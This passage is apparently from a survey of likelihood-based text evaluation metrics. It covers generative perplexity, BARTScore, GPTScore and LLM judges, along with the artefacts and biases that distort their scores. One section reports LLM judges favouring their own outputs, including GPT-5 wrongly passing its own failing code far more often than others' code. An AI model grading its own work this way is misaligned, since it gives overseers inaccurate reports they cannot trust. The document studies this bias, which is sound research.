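Even a small loss of variety can noticeably lower generative perplexity. If the divergence stays the same, lowering the entropy by $\delta$ per token divides generative perplexity by $e^\delta$, so a drop of 0.3 turns a score of 40 into about 30. Pynadath and colleagues show that the ranking of three diffusion models changes when the user slightly adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the sampler favours probable tokens.

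Researchers have also lowered perplexity by accident. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) traced some of the good results for masked diffusion models to 32-bit rounding in the sampler, which made rare tokens appear too rarely. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) reports that samples from one such model, MDLM, had a perplexity of 107.1 with 64-bit sampling and 42.5 with 32-bit sampling, at the same weights and temperature.

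Large drops in generative perplexity are hard to interpret. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a 61% drop for one diffusion model, while the upper bound on the model's validation perplexity fell by only 7%, from 25.5 to 23.8. The larger gain may come from better sampling, which the method is meant to provide, or from less varied text. The method also improved accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, so the evidence for it doesn't rest on generative perplexity alone.

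### Four generators with no training

A generator that emits one perfect sequence is a mathematical extreme, and a real system might never come near it. Franca and Tong tested how easily a bad generator could get a good score. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they built four programs that produce text from counts of common tokens or phrases, without any training or access to the evaluator:

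- Periodic-400 lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end.
- Mirror-5000 draws half a text at random from the 5,000 most common tokens, then copies it to make the other half.
- Phrase bank strings together common five-token phrases.
- Top-64 draws every token independently from the 64 most common.

None of the programs produces sentences. For example, Periodic-400's text begins with a comma and continues "the. to of and a in". GPT-2 large scored 1,024 texts from each program, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The table also gives unigram entropy, the usual safeguard, which rises with the variety of tokens within a text.

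| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Plaid (trained diffusion model) | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| MDLM (trained diffusion model) | 110.5 | 5.64 |

Only one of the 12 trained generators, CoBit-M at 19.3, beat Periodic-400. Shorter cycles did better still, and some scored between 4.73 and 7.14, far below real web text, with unigram entropies in the same range as the trained models'. On a collection of shuffled news sentences, a 64-token cycle scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

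Periodic-400 probably does well because its list starts over after 400 tokens, after which GPT-2 only has to continue a pattern it has already processed. Common words alone don't explain the result, since Top-64 uses even more common ones and scores 99.9. Aiming for the perplexity of human text, as Holtzman and colleagues advise, doesn't help here either, because Periodic-400 is closer to the human figure than Plaid is.

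Some of the four programs are stronger evidence than others. Top-64 and Phrase bank have much lower unigram entropy than real text, so a researcher who looked at both numbers would be suspicious. The same check would not flag Periodic-400 or Mirror-5000.

### Why the entropy check misses it

Unigram entropy uses only the share $\hat p(w)$ of a text's tokens that are the token $w$:

$$H_{\text{uni}} = -\sum_w \hat p(w) \log \hat p(w).$$

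Researchers compute unigram entropy for each text and average the results. Shuffling the words leaves it unchanged, so it contains no information about grammar. It also doesn't capture differences between texts. For example, Periodic-400 spreads its tokens almost evenly over 400 types, so its unigram entropy is near the maximum of $\log 400 \approx 5.99$. But it produces the same text every time, so the entropy that belongs in the decomposition, $H(G)$, is zero.

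Subtracting the true $H(G)$ would leave only the divergence, but nobody can estimate $H(G)$ from a normal number of samples. With about 50,000 possible tokens at each of 1,024 positions, almost every text from a reasonably varied generator is unique. A direct estimate from 1,024 texts then gives $\log 1024$, whether the generator can write a few thousand different texts or billions.

Franca and Tong try a substitute entropy that measures how much the token at each position varies from one text to the next. They divide perplexity by the exponential of this entropy, which removes Periodic-400's advantage because its entropy is zero. Mirror-5000 varies at every position, but the second half of each text adds nothing new. It still beats every trained diffusion model in the benchmark on the corrected score.

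Amin and colleagues prove that adding a second score cannot fix this problem if each score grades one output at a time and researchers average the grades. Under those conditions, a generator with at most two different outputs can achieve the best possible trade-off between any two scores. For example, a generator that endlessly repeated two fluent articles with rich vocabularies would be unbeatable on perplexity and unigram entropy together. The proof still holds with a better evaluator. When Amin and colleagues rescored two diffusion models with Qwen3-8B, a much newer and larger model than GPT-2 large, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those from GPT-2 large.

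A measure can detect this kind of collapse only by comparing outputs with each other or with a collection of human texts. On MAUVE, which compares the outputs with human texts on a scale from 0 to 1, none of Franca and Tong's four programs scores above 0.010, while the lowest-scoring trained model on web text gets 0.307. Amin and colleagues instead have an LLM judge read eight outputs together, rate each one and count the kinds of content. In eight comparisons between MDLM and DiDi-Instruct, a faster model derived from it, both evaluators gave DiDi-Instruct a perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower. The judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven comparisons and equal in the eighth, and found its output more varied in all eight. These ratings come from a language model rather than people and cover 40 texts per setting, but they suggest that a model can have much lower perplexity without producing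 better text.

### How well the score ranks ordinary systems

Periodic-400 produces gibberish built to exploit the score, and nobody would deploy it. A score that fails on such text may still work on real systems. Franca and Tong also collected the data to test this. Nine people compared pairs of 35-word openings, drawn from the 12 trained generators and from real web text, and chose the more fluent and coherent one in each pair. The researchers converted 300 of these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rate chess players.

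| Generator | Rank by perplexity (1 = lowest) | Rank by human Elo (1 = highest) |
|---|---|---|
| CoBit-M | 1 | 9 |
| Plaid | 2 | 2 |
| ELF-M | 3 | 1 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 4 | 5 |
| LangFlow | 5 | 3 |
| FMLM | 6 | 8 |
| SDTT Teacher | 7 | 4 |
| FLM | 8 | 6 |
| RePlaid | 9 | 7 |
| Duo | 10 | 10 |
| SEDD | 11 | 12 |
| MDLM | 12 | 11 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 96, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6 × 96 / (12 × 143), or 0.66. The best of four LLM judges, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached 0.67. On the same 12 generators, the published ratings give about 0.55 for DeepSeek, 0.52 for GPT-5.4 Nano and roughly zero for MiniMax-M3, which rated most pairs as ties. The probabilities from a 2019 model matched human judgments about as well as the ratings from a 550-billion-parameter judge.

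CoBit-M accounts for 64 of the 96 points, and without it ρ would be 0.89. It is also the trained generator that best fits the theory, because it has the lowest perplexity and its outputs overlap with one another far more than those of any other trained model. When Franca and Tong gave it more sampling steps, its perplexity improved but its output moved further from real text.

These figures are rough. With only 12 generators, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for a ρ of 0.66 at about 0.15 to 0.90, so the difference from Nemotron's 0.67 is not meaningful. People saw only 35 words, which is enough to judge fluency but not the coherence of a long article. They also rated ELF-M and Plaid above real web text. The ratings compare systems rather than individual texts.

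Lower perplexity can accompany real improvement even when it comes from changing sampler settings, which easily shift the score. Amin and colleagues lowered MDLM's temperature to 0.9 and went back to 32-bit sampling. At 64 steps, perplexity fell by a factor of nearly four, from 154.9 to 41.3, while the default judge's quality rating rose modestly, from 4.69 to 5.00 out of 10. All five of their LLM judges preferred the adjusted version at every number of steps they tested.

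Franca and Tong recommend LLM judges over generative perplexity. Their human ratings give little reason to prefer the LLM judge Nemotron for ranking the 12 trained generators. The stronger reason to prefer it is that it placed all four untrained programs below every trained model. Perplexity and Nemotron's ratings have a rank correlation of 0.90 across the trained generators, but 0.46 when the four programs are included. A developer who has tuned a system to lower its perplexity can't assume that the 0.90 correlation still applies. Nemotron would still miss a generator that repeated one excellent article because, like perplexity, it scores outputs one at a time.

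## What changes the score without changing the quality

A text can get a better likelihood score without being any better if it is longer, repeats a phrase or was written by a model related to the evaluator.

Much of the evidence comes from two groups of researchers who edited good human writing and scored it again. Wang and colleagues scored 2,786 passages from WikiText-2, each 3 to 481 tokens long, with GPT-2 large. The passages come from Wikipedia articles that have passed a quality review, so a sound measure should give them fairly similar scores.

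He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, deliberately damaged good texts, for example by cutting off the end or switching sentences. A score fails a test if the damaged texts do not score worse on average than the originals, or if their scores do not keep getting worse as the damage increases. They tested GPT-2 large's perplexity on 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens, and BARTScore on translations and on summaries of 100 news articles. Such tests can show which errors a score misses, but not how often real systems make them.

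### Length and position

In Wang and colleagues' data, passages shorter than 25 tokens varied widely in perplexity, mostly between 100 and 1,000. Perplexity fell as length increased and became fairly stable above about 100 tokens. Part of this pattern may reflect the kind of text rather than its length. WikiText-2 stores section headings on separate lines, so some of the shortest passages are probably headings, which are hard to predict.

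The examples in the paper's appendix avoid that problem because they split and join the same words. The sentence about Nero's rulings has a perplexity of 77.3 on its own, and the next one, about his obsession with popularity, has 187.9. Joined, they score 60.6, better than either alone. Given these scores and the sentence lengths, the second sentence has a perplexity of roughly 40 when it follows the first, because GPT-2 has already processed the name and the subject.

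A short text consists mostly of early tokens, which have little context before them. A system that gives short answers will therefore score worse on perplexity than one that gives long answers, even if people like both equally. The simplest remedy is to compare only texts of similar length, preferably above 100 tokens.

*DIFFSCORE* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) directly examines how a token's position affects its score. Its method, DiffScore, hides random tokens of a text and has a diffusion language model predict each one from the words on both sides. On news summaries, the paper reports a mean positional standard deviation of 5.61 for BARTScore's token scores and 2.31 for DiffScore's, and calls this a 2.4-fold reduction in bias. But BARTScore's values are also larger, and as a proportion of the average score, the two spreads are almost equal, at 0.181 and 0.174.

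Better evidence for the position effect comes from Lai and colleagues, who report that BARTScore gives systematically lower scores to the first five tokens of a summary. BARTScore has the whole article before it scores the first token, so supplying a source does not remove the effect. A summary can start in many ways, and each word narrows what can follow.

Word order can change the score too. Lai and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of sentences that state the same invented fact in opposite orders, such as that a woman authored a book and that the book was authored by her. If order made no difference, the 200 facts would rank in the same order by score in both versions. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.267 for BARTScore and 0.471 for DiffScore, so predicting from context on both sides reduces the problem but leaves much of it. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since readers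 can find one version more natural.

The position of damage in a text also affects MAUVE, the measure that detected Franca and Tong's four untrained programs. In each paragraph, He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, MAUVE was 0.961 for the undamaged text, 0.949 with damage at the start and 0.005 with damage at the end. Damage at the end mattered more because MAUVE represents each text by the model's internal state at the last token, and GPT-2 draws mostly on nearby tokens. With RoBERTa, a model that processes text in both directions, damage at the start lowered MAUVE from 0.969 to 0.037.

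### Repeated words and phrases

Wang and colleagues took the last few tokens of every passage and added copies of them to the end.

| Tokens copied | Copies added | Mean perplexity | Share of passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412.0 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 87.8 | 24.6% |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50.2 | 39.2% |
| Last 5 | 3 | 21.9 | 0.9% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 35.7 | 2.4% |
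| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

The means are misleading. Adding one extra copy of the last token cut mean perplexity by 43%, yet perplexity rose in 70% of the passages. A few extreme values must have driven the mean, and the standard deviation of the original perplexities, 3,546, also suggests this. For example, if nine passages have a perplexity of 40 and a tenth has 4,000, the mean is 436. If the nine rise to 44 and the tenth falls to 2,000, the mean drops to about 240, even though perplexity rose in nine of the ten passages.

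The last column doesn't have this weakness, but it supports a narrower conclusion. GPT-2 usually penalizes a single doubled token, which in most of these passages is probably a doubled full stop, but it doesn't penalize a repeated phrase for long. Three extra copies of the last five tokens lowered perplexity in 99% of passages, and 12 copies of the last ten lowered it in all of them.

Repeating text lowers perplexity because perplexity averages over all tokens. After a few copies, the evaluator assigns the next copied token a probability close to 1, so each one adds almost nothing to the total negative log-probability but still counts in the length. If a passage of 80 tokens has a perplexity of 40, adding 120 almost certain copied tokens lowers it to $40^{80/200}$, or about 4.4. This ninefold drop is probably closer to what happens to an ordinary passage than the 85-fold drop in the mean.

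He et al. found the same effect in longer paragraphs, where extreme values should matter less. When they added copies of each paragraph's last four tokens, average perplexity fell from 21.8 to 15.5 with 10 copies, 10.7 with 20 and 8.1 with 30. BARTScore needed more copies to improve. For summaries scored from their source articles, it worsened from −1.38 to −1.49 with 10 copies, but with 30 it rose to −1.09, better than the original score.

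Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them would stop repetition from improving the score, because an extra token can never raise the sum. But the sum is biased towards short texts, so a separate repetition count is more practical. He and colleagues use the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same text, which rose from 0.007 to 0.165 after 10 copies. This measure would also detect Periodic-400, the looping word list that passes the unigram entropy check, since around 60% of its four-token sequences are repeats.

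### Punctuation

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, removing the last punctuation mark of each passage raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. Readers would hardly notice a missing final full stop, so the first increase looks far too large for the change in quality.

A full stop after a complete sentence is easy to predict, so removing it takes an easy token out of the average and raises perplexity. Suppose a text has a perplexity of 100 and the evaluator gives its final full stop a probability of 0.5. Removing the full stop leaves the words and their probabilities unchanged, but perplexity rises to 123 if the text had 20 tokens, or to 104 if it had 100.

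The reported means are less reliable than the arithmetic. Their standard deviations are again very large, at 1,009 before the edit and 2,196 after it. The starting mean also differs from the 412 in the repetition experiment. Wang and colleagues explain that they did not filter out the shortest passages this time. Including those passages should have lowered the average length, but the unfiltered set averages 102 tokens, compared with 86.5 for the filtered set. They also report a "normal ratio" of 12.5% for removing the last mark. In the repetition experiment, that term meant the share of passages whose perplexity rose. If it means the same here, removing the mark lowered perplexity in most passages, and a minority caused the increase in the mean.

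It is therefore unclear how a typical passage responds, but the paper's plot of individual passages shows the largest changes in short ones, as expected from the arithmetic. Anyone comparing two systems on short outputs should check that both end their sentences the same way. Otherwise, a formatting habit or a token limit that cuts off one system's last sentence could decide the comparison.

### Stock phrases, missing endings and copied sources

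He and colleagues also built meaningless texts by randomly stringing together the most common four-token phrases on Wikipedia, such as "in the middle of" and "the top of the". Real paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6, while strings of the 100 most common phrases scored 18.2 and strings of the top 10 scored 4.5. GPT-2 assigned low probabilities to the start of each phrase and high ones to its end, so most tokens in a familiar phrase were easy to predict. Repetition must also have lowered the perplexity of the strings built from only 10 phrases.

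Strings of the top 100 three-token phrases scored 27.4, slightly worse than real text, so the trick depends on having enough predictable tokens for each hard-to-predict one. BARTScore passed this test on translations and summaries, probably because random phrases are unrelated to the source or reference. The test does not cover the harder case of fluent stock phrases in an otherwise relevant text.

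BARTScore was less reliable at detecting truncation. On news summaries, removing the end of the text did not reliably lower the score, whether it was computed from the source article or from a reference summary. Each token's probability depends only on earlier tokens, so cutting off the end leaves the probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged. The evaluator can detect the missing ending only if the program also scores an end-of-text marker. Without that marker, a summed score can only improve when tokens are removed, and an averaged score improves whenever the missing part was harder to predict than the rest.

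GPT-2's perplexity passed the truncation test, but it rose only slightly, probably because the last tokens of a paragraph have the most context and are easier than average to predict, so removing them raises the average perplexity. That effect has little to do with detecting that a text stops too soon.

The remedy is to score the reference given the summary, because this direction responds to omissions. In He and colleagues' tests, this version of BARTScore penalized truncation but failed when they switched the order of sentences, removed prepositions or corrupted punctuation. They recommend reporting it alongside the other versions.

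The simplest way to inflate the averaged score is to copy the source. When He and colleagues submitted an entire news article as its own summary, it got a BARTScore of −0.37, compared with −1.38 for the human summaries, because each copied word is easy to predict from a prompt that contains it. The summed score correctly fell from −83 to −166, but only because the article is so long. A length limit or a check for overlap with the source would catch copying without changing how the score is calculated.

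### Text from the evaluator's relatives

A likelihood evaluator tends to give better scores to text from the same model or a closely related one. In the decomposition of generative perplexity from the previous section, the divergence term is zero if the evaluator and generator are the same model and the sampling is unmodified. For any other generator, this term raises perplexity whether the text is worse, better or merely different, and only less varied text can offset the increase.

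He et al. fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, had them continue passages, and scored the continuations with the original models and with OPT-2.7B. The table gives the perplexities.

| Evaluator | Text from GPT-2 small | Text from GPT-2 medium | Text from GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21.1 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 23.2 | 17.5 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 22.9 | 18.6 | 15.0 |
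| OPT-2.7B | 24.2 | 19.1 | 17.2 |

Each of the three GPT-2 evaluators gives its best score to the generator of its own size, so at most one of them can be right about which generator is best. The smallest generator scores best under GPT-2 small and worst under OPT-2.7B. The study assumes that the larger generators write better, but no people rated the texts to check this.

The bias was just as consistent when He and colleagues rebuilt BARTScore on two sizes of BART and two of T5. All four evaluators ranked summaries from their own model first. The generators used beam search, so each was in effect optimizing its matching evaluator's score. The bias was weaker when the evaluators scored summaries given a reference instead of the article.

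*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) reports a larger test of 20 likelihood evaluators, including versions of BARTScore, T5Score and GPTScore, on summaries of 500 documents from each of two news collections. Evaluators tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own model, most clearly when the evaluator and summarizer also matched in size and fine-tuning data. The bias was again stronger without a reference, and people commonly use these scores without one to check factual accuracy.

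The study provides weaker evidence of how large the advantage is. Liu and colleagues rescaled each evaluator's scores so that its lowest-scoring system got 0 and its highest got 1, which makes a tiny gap look the same as a huge one. Only a few of the systems had human ratings. On one set of 100 articles, experts rated BART's and T5's summaries almost equally, with averages of 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5, while T5 evaluators tended to favour T5 and BART evaluators tended to favour BART.

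Length explains some of the evaluators' apparent bias towards text from their own model family. GPTScore evaluators also gave high scores to summaries from BART, which were among the longest. Liu and colleagues found that most BARTScore and GPTScore evaluators gave higher scores to longer summaries, while evaluators fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries, gave higher scores to short ones. Summing log-probabilities would normally penalize length, so the researchers probably averaged them. Long summaries may also contain more text copied from the article.

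#### LLM judges

LLM judges can favour their own writing too. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight judges with human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-percentage-point gap was the largest of the eight.

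One study tested whether judges choose whatever is most predictable to them. It computed the perplexity of both answers under the judge, then compared the judge's choices with people's at each level of difference in perplexity. Four of the six older open models and all the Llama models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most judges, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself.

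Wataoka and colleagues could not test whether low perplexity explains self-preference in GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because they could not get its perplexities. One of the open models, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did and found its own answers more predictable, yet showed a slight bias against them. Low perplexity may contribute to self-preference, but it was not enough to produce it in that model.

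Later work also suggests that perplexity only partly explains a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge choose between a Chinese and an English answer, and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between its preference and the difference in log perplexity. Squaring those values shows that the difference accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge still leaned towards English when the difference in perplexity was the same. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the style of the answer and the data used in the judge's later training also affect how much a judge favours its own answers.

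A text's style could reveal which model wrote it, even when the subject changes. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) measured how many character sequences texts share and found that each model's texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to other models' texts.

Some of the measured self-preference may reflect the judge's inability to solve a problem rather than who wrote the answer. When a judge cannot solve a problem, it may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it, and its own wrong answers come from these same problems. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by comparing a judge's votes for itself with its votes for another model in the same position. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. These accounted for about 90% of the total measured self-preference, so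 the correction mostly removed weak cases.

Judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code would pass specific tests, then ran the tests. Among tests that the code failed, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to wrongly pass its own code than code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, so that ratio compares rare errors. On a set of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, only two of 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias.

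To limit self-preference, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for evaluation, or taking a majority vote among several judges and excluding any related to the system under test. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a vote among five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. For likelihood scores, a user can at least rescore the same texts with an unrelated model, as in the OPT-2.7B row of the table, and distrust any ranking that changes.

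### Subtracting what is predictable anyway

Most of these effects come from tokens that are easy to predict for reasons unrelated to quality. One way to reduce them is to score the text twice, with and without its source, and subtract:

$$\text{PMI}(h, S) = \log p(h \mid S) - \log p(h).$$

The pointwise mutual information between text $h$ and source $S$ is the log-probability of $h$ given $S$ minus its log-probability without $S$. A stock phrase or a closing full stop is about equally probable in both cases, so it largely cancels out. Each token of a repeated phrase adds close to zero, so repetition lowers the average difference per token if that average is positive.

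Lai and colleagues took each summary's BARTScore with the source article and subtracted its score with the source removed. The average difference was +2.61 for ordinary summaries, −0.26 for fluent summaries of the wrong article, and +2.27 for summaries of the right article whose words had been scrambled and repeated. The subtraction therefore isolates the connection to the source but loses most of the information about fluency. It also can't correct plain perplexity, which is computed without a source.

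Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, subtract a weaker model's probability from a stronger one's:

$$\text{ContrastScore}(h) = \sum_t \log \left| p_{\text{strong}}(h_t) - \gamma\, p_{\text{weak}}(h_t) \right|,$$

where both probabilities depend on the source and the earlier tokens, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose both models give a repeated word a probability of 0.9, while a name from the source gets 0.6 from the strong model and 0.1 from the weak one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the repeated word's value falls to 0.45 and the name's to 0.55, so the name now counts as the better token.

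Wang, Larionov and colleagues report that the method reduces the preference for long and for probable texts in translation and summarization. But because the formula takes an absolute value, a token can get a much better score when the strong model gives it a far lower probability. If the weak model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, a strong-model probability of 0.2 makes the difference zero, and the score drops to minus infinity. A strong-model probability of 0.01 makes the absolute difference 0.19, which gives a much higher score.

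## Agreement with human ratings on general text

Despite these biases, a likelihood score would be useful if it usually ranked ordinary texts the way people do. Researchers have tested this most often on news summaries, but also on translations, restaurant descriptions, conversations and stories.

### The original GPTScore tests

Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore on 37 combinations of dataset and quality aspect, but sampled only 40 articles from each summary dataset to save on GPT-3 fees. SummEval contains ratings of news summaries generated by 16 systems. REALSumm contains summaries from 25 systems, rated for coverage, the share of a reference summary's content that the generated summary includes.

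The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, computed for each article and then averaged. The first four columns show results on SummEval, and the GPTScore rows use prompts with an instruction. BERTScore compares a text with a reference using a model's internal representations of the words.

| Score | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Coherence | Coverage (REALSumm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
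| ROUGE-1 | 0.208 | 0.148 | 0.262 | 0.141 | 0.464 |
| BERTScore | 0.197 | 0.237 | 0.347 | 0.259 | 0.384 |
| BARTScore | 0.308 | 0.246 | 0.289 | 0.297 | 0.431 |
| BARTScore trained on news summaries | 0.358 | 0.381 | 0.359 | 0.425 | 0.429 |
| GPTScore, GPT-2 medium | 0.353 | 0.307 | 0.283 | 0.392 | 0.433 |
| GPTScore, GPT-2 XL | 0.361 | 0.331 | 0.280 | 0.399 | 0.410 |
| GPTScore, Flan-T5 XL | 0.436 | 0.421 | 0.344 | 0.470 | 0.438 |
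| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 | 0.475 | 0.410 | 0.343 | 0.401 | 0.339 |

On SummEval, GPT-2 medium agrees with human ratings much better than ROUGE-1 does on consistency, fluency and coherence, but its lead on relevance is only 0.02. Unlike ROUGE-1, it needs no reference text. The version of BARTScore trained on news summaries beats GPT-2 medium on all four aspects, although the two models are about the same size.

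A much larger evaluator improves agreement with human ratings on only some aspects of text quality. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-001 has nearly 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium, and its correlation is 0.12 higher for consistency and 0.10 higher for fluency, but only 0.01 higher for coherence. In the OPT family, going from 350 million to 66 billion parameters raises the correlation for consistency from 0.355 to 0.453 but lowers it for coherence from 0.376 to 0.359.

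None of the 19 evaluators agrees with human ratings of coverage as closely as ROUGE-1 does. ROUGE-1 counts how many of the reference's words appear in the summary, which is close to what the human raters were counting.

The same evaluator can agree much better with human ratings on other texts, so a correlation depends on the texts as well as the scoring method. On Newsroom, which has summaries by seven systems, GPT-2 medium's correlations range from 0.62 to 0.72 over four aspects. The seven systems probably differ more in quality than SummEval's 16, which makes their outputs easier to rank. On translations from Chinese, GPT-2 medium's correlation with fluency ratings is only 0.094, or 0.151 with examples in the prompt.

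### How much the instruction adds

GPTScore is distinctive in letting the user name the aspect to be judged in the prompt. Doing this for fluency raised GPT-2 medium's agreement with human ratings on SummEval by about 0.03, which means that it orders roughly one more pair of summaries in a hundred the way people do.

The instruction added an average of 0.010 for consistency, 0.014 for fluency, 0.009 for relevance and 0.022 for coherence across all 19 evaluators. The mean gain was 0.012 over the 19 pairs of dataset and aspect outside conversation.

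Sampling error is larger than that. A rank correlation over 16 summaries has a standard error of about 0.26, so the average over 40 articles has a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% margin of about 0.08 either way. Comparing two prompts on the same articles is more precise, because differences in article difficulty affect both. Even so, Fu and colleagues mark a change from 0.427 to 0.428 as statistically significant, which is hard to believe with 40 articles. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic measures, cites earlier work that found wide confidence intervals for summarization scores in general.

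The largest gain was for GPT-2 medium, which was not trained to follow instructions. On SFRES, a set of restaurant descriptions from San Francisco, adding an instruction raised its correlation with fluency ratings from 0.187 to 0.348. The average correlation for the Flan-T5 models, which were trained on instructions, fell from 0.220 to 0.178. The instruction was to convert the reference into "another expression", so GPT-2 may have benefited from the indication that a paraphrase comes next, and not from the request for natural wording. In their preprint, Fu and colleagues likewise observe that instructions helped GPT-2 and OPT more consistently than Flan-T5 on summaries.

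### Conversations and text-davinci-003

For conversations, GPTScore is the model's probability of answering "Yes" to a question about the chatbot. Fu and colleagues tested only GPT-3 models on this task, not GPT-2. They used the FED dataset, in which people rated both single replies and whole conversations. DynaEval, a model trained on conversations, was the better of the two baselines built for dialogue.

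| Ratings | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 | DynaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations, average of 10 aspects | 0.543 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Diversity of replies | 0.628 | −0.066 | 0.378 |
| Inquisitiveness | 0.503 | −0.101 | 0.410 |
| Single replies, average of 8 aspects | 0.383 | 0.328 | 0.256 |
| Interest | 0.501 | 0.224 | 0.327 |
| Fluency | 0.160 | 0.367 | 0.171 |

The newer GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, trails the older one by 0.408 on whole conversations and by 0.055 on single replies. The averages in the paper's table clearly show these gaps, although its text swaps the two figures.

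The gap on whole conversations is too large to be sampling error. With 100 conversations, each correlation has a margin of about 0.2 either way, and the two models' correlations differ by 0.69 on diversity. On SummEval, the newer model does better than text-davinci-001 on relevance (0.381 against 0.343) and coherence (0.434 against 0.401), so it isn't a worse evaluator in general.

The problem therefore seems to come from scoring the answer "Yes". Training on human feedback could have changed the model's probability of answering "Yes" regardless of the conversation. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would partly correct for this, but Fu and colleagues scored only "Yes". Users who switch to a newer model should check its scores against human ratings again, because a more capable model isn't necessarily a better evaluator.

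### A newer test with GPT-2 large

In 2026, Lai and colleagues tested GPTScore again, with GPT-2 large as the evaluator, as a baseline for their own method, DiffScore. DiffScore uses a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters to score hidden tokens. It hides 20 random selections of tokens in turn, from a few tokens to nearly all of them, and averages the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens.

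The user measures faithfulness by hiding the summary's tokens and leaving the article visible, and measures coverage by doing the reverse. For fluency, the program leaves the article out. Lai and colleagues tested the diffusion model both as released and after further training on about 300,000 news articles with summaries.

They also ran G-Eval, an LLM judge that uses GPT-4. GPT-4 receives a prompt listing evaluation steps and fills in a score. G-Eval then averages the scores from 20 answers, weighted by their probabilities.

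| Score | Translation (Kendall's τ) | Summaries (mixed measures) | Data-to-text (Spearman's ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScore, GPT-2 large | 0.312 | 0.477 | 0.208 |
| BARTScore | 0.342 | 0.519 | 0.240 |
| BERTScore | 0.343 | 0.273 | 0.207 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.306 | 0.460 | 0.245 |
| DiffScore | 0.345 | 0.528 | 0.245 |
| DiffScore trained on news | 0.356 | 0.544 | 0.310 |

On these averages, GPT-2 large is about as good as a GPT-4 judge, which would be remarkable. The details don't support that.

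For summaries, the average combines Spearman and Pearson correlations with the proportion of correct choices, which would be 0.5 under random guessing. Four of its 12 figures come from Newsroom, the smallest collection, where GPTScore does especially well. Without Newsroom, the averages are 0.462 for BARTScore, 0.449 for G-Eval and 0.382 for GPTScore. On SummEval, G-Eval scores higher than GPTScore on fluency (0.486 against 0.324), relevance (0.400 against 0.250) and consistency (0.412 against 0.386), but lower on coherence (0.321 against 0.382).

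For translation, G-Eval's results range from 0.12 for Finnish to 0.52 for Russian across seven language pairs, which Lai and colleagues call instability. But all seven figures are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if the judge had made only 100 comparisons per language. In that case, each figure would have a margin of error of about 0.19 either way, and chance could explain much of the variation. G-Eval's average of 0.306 would also not differ reliably from GPTScore's 0.312.

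The clearest differences are in cost and speed. Lai and colleagues estimate that scoring SummEval's 1,600 summaries costs $48 to $96 with G-Eval, compared with about $1.15 with DiffScore. BARTScore is nearly 90 times as fast as DiffScore because it processes each text once with a far smaller model.

#### Does hiding tokens help?

DiffScore's model is at least ten times as large as GPTScore's or BARTScore's, so its lead over them doesn't show that predicting hidden tokens works better than predicting the next one. OPT-6.7B is a fairer comparison because it is an ordinary left-to-right model closer in size to DiffScore's. In Fu and colleagues' test with instructions, it scored 0.457 for consistency, 0.376 for fluency and 0.368 for coherence on SummEval. The untrained DiffScore scored 0.477, 0.382 and 0.328. The samples of articles differ, but these results don't suggest a large advantage for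 DiffScore.

Lai and colleagues also tried a second diffusion model, Dream, which has 7 billion parameters. Without further training its scores were close to random.

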